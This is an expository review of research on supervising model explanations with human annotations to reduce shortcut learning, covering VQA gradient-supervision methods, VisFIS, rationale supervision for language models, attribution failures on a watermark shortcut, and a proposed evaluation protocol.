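In visual question answering, a model answers a question about an image, such as what color a cat's eyes are. Models often answer from the question alone because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CP dataset exposes this by making the common answers in the test set different from those in the training set. Two methods from 2019, HINT and SCR, supervise gradients to make models use the relevant parts of the image. HINT trains the model to rank image regions as human attention maps do, while SCR mainly penalizes the model when unimportant regions affect the correct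 answer more than important ones. Both improved test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points.

In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with wrong targets. The table gives test accuracy on VQA-CP, averaged over five runs.

| Target | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Human importance scores | 48.2% | 49.1% |
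| Human scores reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random scores | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| New random scores in every epoch | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The wrong targets worked as well as the human ones. Shrestha and colleagues suggest the losses act as general regularization, disrupting training enough for the model to forget which answers were common. Accuracy on the training data fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. On VQAv2, a related dataset without the change in common answers, both methods with human targets lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%.

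They also tried a loss that uses no image regions and pushes the score of every answer, right or wrong, toward zero. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the training data was enough to reach 48.9% on VQA-CP.

Human targets had some effect on which image regions the models relied on. With these targets, the most influential region was not among the three most relevant for 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's. These rates are high, but they were higher with wrong targets. The human targets may therefore have slightly improved the models' use of the image without contributing to the gain in accuracy. Such gains are also unusually easy to achieve on VQA-CP, because anything that weakens a model's preference for common answers tends to help.

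In 2022, Ying, Hase and Bansal, in *VISFIS*, developed a method for which correct targets did matter. Their loss, VisFIS, combines the usual prediction loss with four others, which train the model to:

- answer correctly when it sees only the important regions,
- be unsure when it sees only the unimportant regions,
- have small gradients on the unimportant regions,
- have gradients that match the human importance scores.

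The VisFIS experiments used three datasets, each with a shifted test set in which the mix of question types differed from training. One control used VisFIS with random importance scores. Another trained the model to answer from random subsets of regions, which requires no annotations. The table gives accuracy on the shifted test sets.

| Dataset | Labels alone | Random subsets | VisFIS, human targets | VisFIS, random targets |
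|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 36.8% | 39.1% | 43.8% | 33.3% |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.8% | 31.7% | 34.9% | 29.9% |
| VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.8% | 29.3% | 31.2% | 27.5% |

On CLEVR-XAI, human targets beat random ones by 10.5 points, but this overstates their value because training on random targets made the model worse. Compared with the better annotation-free method, the gain was 4.7 points. Accuracy on ordinary test data also rose, from 71.4% to 72.8%, which would be surprising if VisFIS had only reduced the model's reliance on common answers. With a stronger pretrained model, the gain on shifted data was only about 1 point.

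This result is compatible with the earlier one. Ying and colleagues found that losses like those of HINT and SCR generally did no better than the methods without annotations. VisFIS differs in that two of its four losses train the model to answer from partly hidden images, which constrains the model's behavior as well as its gradients.

Ying and colleagues also examined when plausible explanations accompany correct answers. They grouped 4 million predictions by how faithful the explanation was. To measure faithfulness, they kept or removed the regions the explanation ranked highest and recorded the change in the model's confidence. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about 12.5% for the least plausible to about 90% for the most plausible. Among the least faithful, that chance varied very little with plausibility.

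The VisFIS paper concludes that supervision helps by making faithful explanations more plausible, but the evidence is correlational, and easy questions may lead to both good explanations and correct answers. Average plausibility was a poor guide to accuracy. On CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS was more accurate than training on labels alone, but its explanations were less plausible, with a rank correlation with human scores of 0.23 compared with 0.29.

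Other tests of what a model relies on did not predict its accuracy on shifted data. These included the model's accuracy when given only the important regions and the stability of its answers when the unimportant regions changed. Across models, ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding these measures to the prediction lowered the correlation slightly, to 0.852.

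Accuracy on a shifted test set is also an unreliable measure of whether a model uses the right part of the image. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, sorted models' answers by whether they were correct and whether they depended on the relevant objects. On a shifted version of GQA, a standard model answered 44.6% of questions correctly, but two-thirds of those correct answers did not depend properly on the relevant objects. The proportion was about the same for a stronger model with 53.5% accuracy. Some of these answers may have been lucky guesses, but there were too many of them for accuracy to show that a model used the right part of the image.

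### Mixed results with text

For text, annotators can mark the words that justify a label. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) used such marks as targets for the attention weights in the last layer of four small language models. They tested 14 versions of tasks from six datasets, including sentiment analysis and hate speech detection, with three seeds for each combination.

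| Model | Tasks where average F1 rose | Share of these with a consistent gain |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 6 of 14 | 83% |
| Pythia | 7 of 14 | 43% |
| ModernBERT | 8 of 14 | 25% |
| GPT-Neo | 6 of 14 | 0% |

Average F1 rose in 27 of the 56 combinations, but the gain was consistent in only about 10. Even the consistent gains are uncertain, because Kamp and colleagues judged them by resampling three runs. The largest benefit they highlight was in BERT's ability to recognize arguments on topics that were not in the training data, where F1 rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

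Kamp and colleagues expected the marked words to help most when those words alone were enough to predict the label, but they found no reliable relationship. On hate speech, targets that included every word marked by at least one annotator mostly worked better than targets limited to words marked by all annotators.

When supervision doesn't raise accuracy, the model may already have been using the marked words. Kamp and colleagues also note that supervision may have steered the model away from a shortcut that still worked on the test set, in which case the supervision could have succeeded without raising accuracy. They compared supervised models only with models trained on labels alone, so any gains could have come from adding a second loss rather than from the words that loss favored.

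### Attributions that follow salience

Attribution maps may not reveal whether a model has learned a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs, so a network could use it as a shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of the photographs of each animal, and in the third it did not appear at all.

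The networks from the first condition did use the watermark. Their AUC was 0.92 on test images with the same imbalance but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs. Networks from the second condition scored 0.89 on both.

The attributions barely reflected this difference. Clark and colleagues used five attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP. When a watermark was visible, its area typically received about twice the average importance, regardless of how the network had been trained. Without a watermark, the same area received about average importance. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained 45–67% of the variation in the area's relative importance, while whether the watermark had been a shortcut or equally common in both classes during training explained at most 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use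 the network, produced similar maps.

One likely reason is that Integrated Gradients scales each score by the pixel's distance from a baseline, usually zero, so bright pixels tend to get large scores. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the color values reversed, so that zero meant white but the images looked the same. In networks whose training data included watermarks, adding the bright watermark then lowered the importance that three of the five methods, including Integrated Gradients, assigned to its area.

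The attributions may still have been faithful, because a watermark can affect a network's output even if the network never learned to associate it with dogs, for example by obscuring part of the animal. The importance measure also ignored whether a score counted for or against a class. The experiment covered one type of convolutional network with default explanation settings, and did not include the plain input gradients that the 2017 penalty uses. But someone looking at the maps would have found it very hard to tell which networks relied on the watermark, while the drop in AUC on balanced images made this clear.

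### A test protocol

A convincing test of supervision needs several comparisons, because each rules out a different explanation for an apparent success.

A **random-target control** trains the same network with the same loss on wrong targets. Swapping masks between images works well because it keeps their sizes and shapes. If the wrong targets help as much as the right ones, the gain doesn't come from the information in the targets. Swapped masks can still be partly right when objects tend to appear in the center, so it helps to try reversed masks too. The test also needs a network trained without targets. Without that comparison, VisFIS would have appeared to gain 10.5 points from human annotations instead of 4.7.

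**Matched smoothing** gives this unsupervised network the same opportunity to become less sensitive to its inputs. Ghitu and colleagues' experiments with R4 suggested that weight decay may have been responsible for many earlier gains, so the researcher should tune weight decay and the learning rate equally carefully for both networks. Another useful comparison is a network with a gradient penalty on every feature, because Ross and colleagues note that this penalty can improve generalization by itself. If the supervised network still does better, general smoothing is unlikely to explain the difference. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy, because a large drop suggests that the loss works mainly by disrupting learning.

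**Interventions on the shortcut** directly test whether the network relies on it. The researcher changes the shortcut while keeping the core feature fixed, and measures how much the differences between class scores change. This can expose a network that matches its targets on the data but still uses the shortcut elsewhere, or one that has only shifted its class scores. The researcher should also change the core feature while keeping the shortcut fixed, because a network that responds to almost nothing would pass the first test. Bilodeau and colleagues used altered inputs in a similar way to check attributions. The alterations should include changes that could occur in use, such as removing the object, because a network that resists added noise may still respond to removal.

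If the researcher can make a version of the training data in which the shortcut is uninformative, a network trained on it shows how much improvement is possible. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, the AUC on balanced test images was 0.790 after training on data with the shortcut and 0.886 after training on balanced data. Supervision that raised the AUC from 0.790 to 0.862 would close three-quarters of that gap.

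**Held-out shifts** can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to alter. In Rieger and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, a penalty on colored patches left the networks relying on rulers, and a test that altered only the patches would not have shown this. Images from new hospitals or cameras may expose such a problem if the shortcut works differently there. The researcher must not use these images to choose the penalty strength, since the result would then partly reflect that choice. The researcher should also report ordinary test accuracy and use more than one kind of shift, so that a method can't succeed just by avoiding the most common training answers. Reich and Schultz found that models can answer many shifted questions without using the right evidence, so these tests can't replace interventions.

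Each method must be trained with several seeds to rule out luck. In Heo and colleagues' skin-lesion experiment, worst-group accuracy with the gradient penalty had a standard deviation of 7.4 points between runs. If two methods both vary this much and each is run three times, the difference between their averages has a standard error of $7.4\sqrt{2/3} \approx 6.0$ points, so a 4-point gain could easily be chance. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take about 28 runs of each method. If the test also compares SHAP scores, recomputing them several times for one fixed network shows how much of their variation comes from the approximation.
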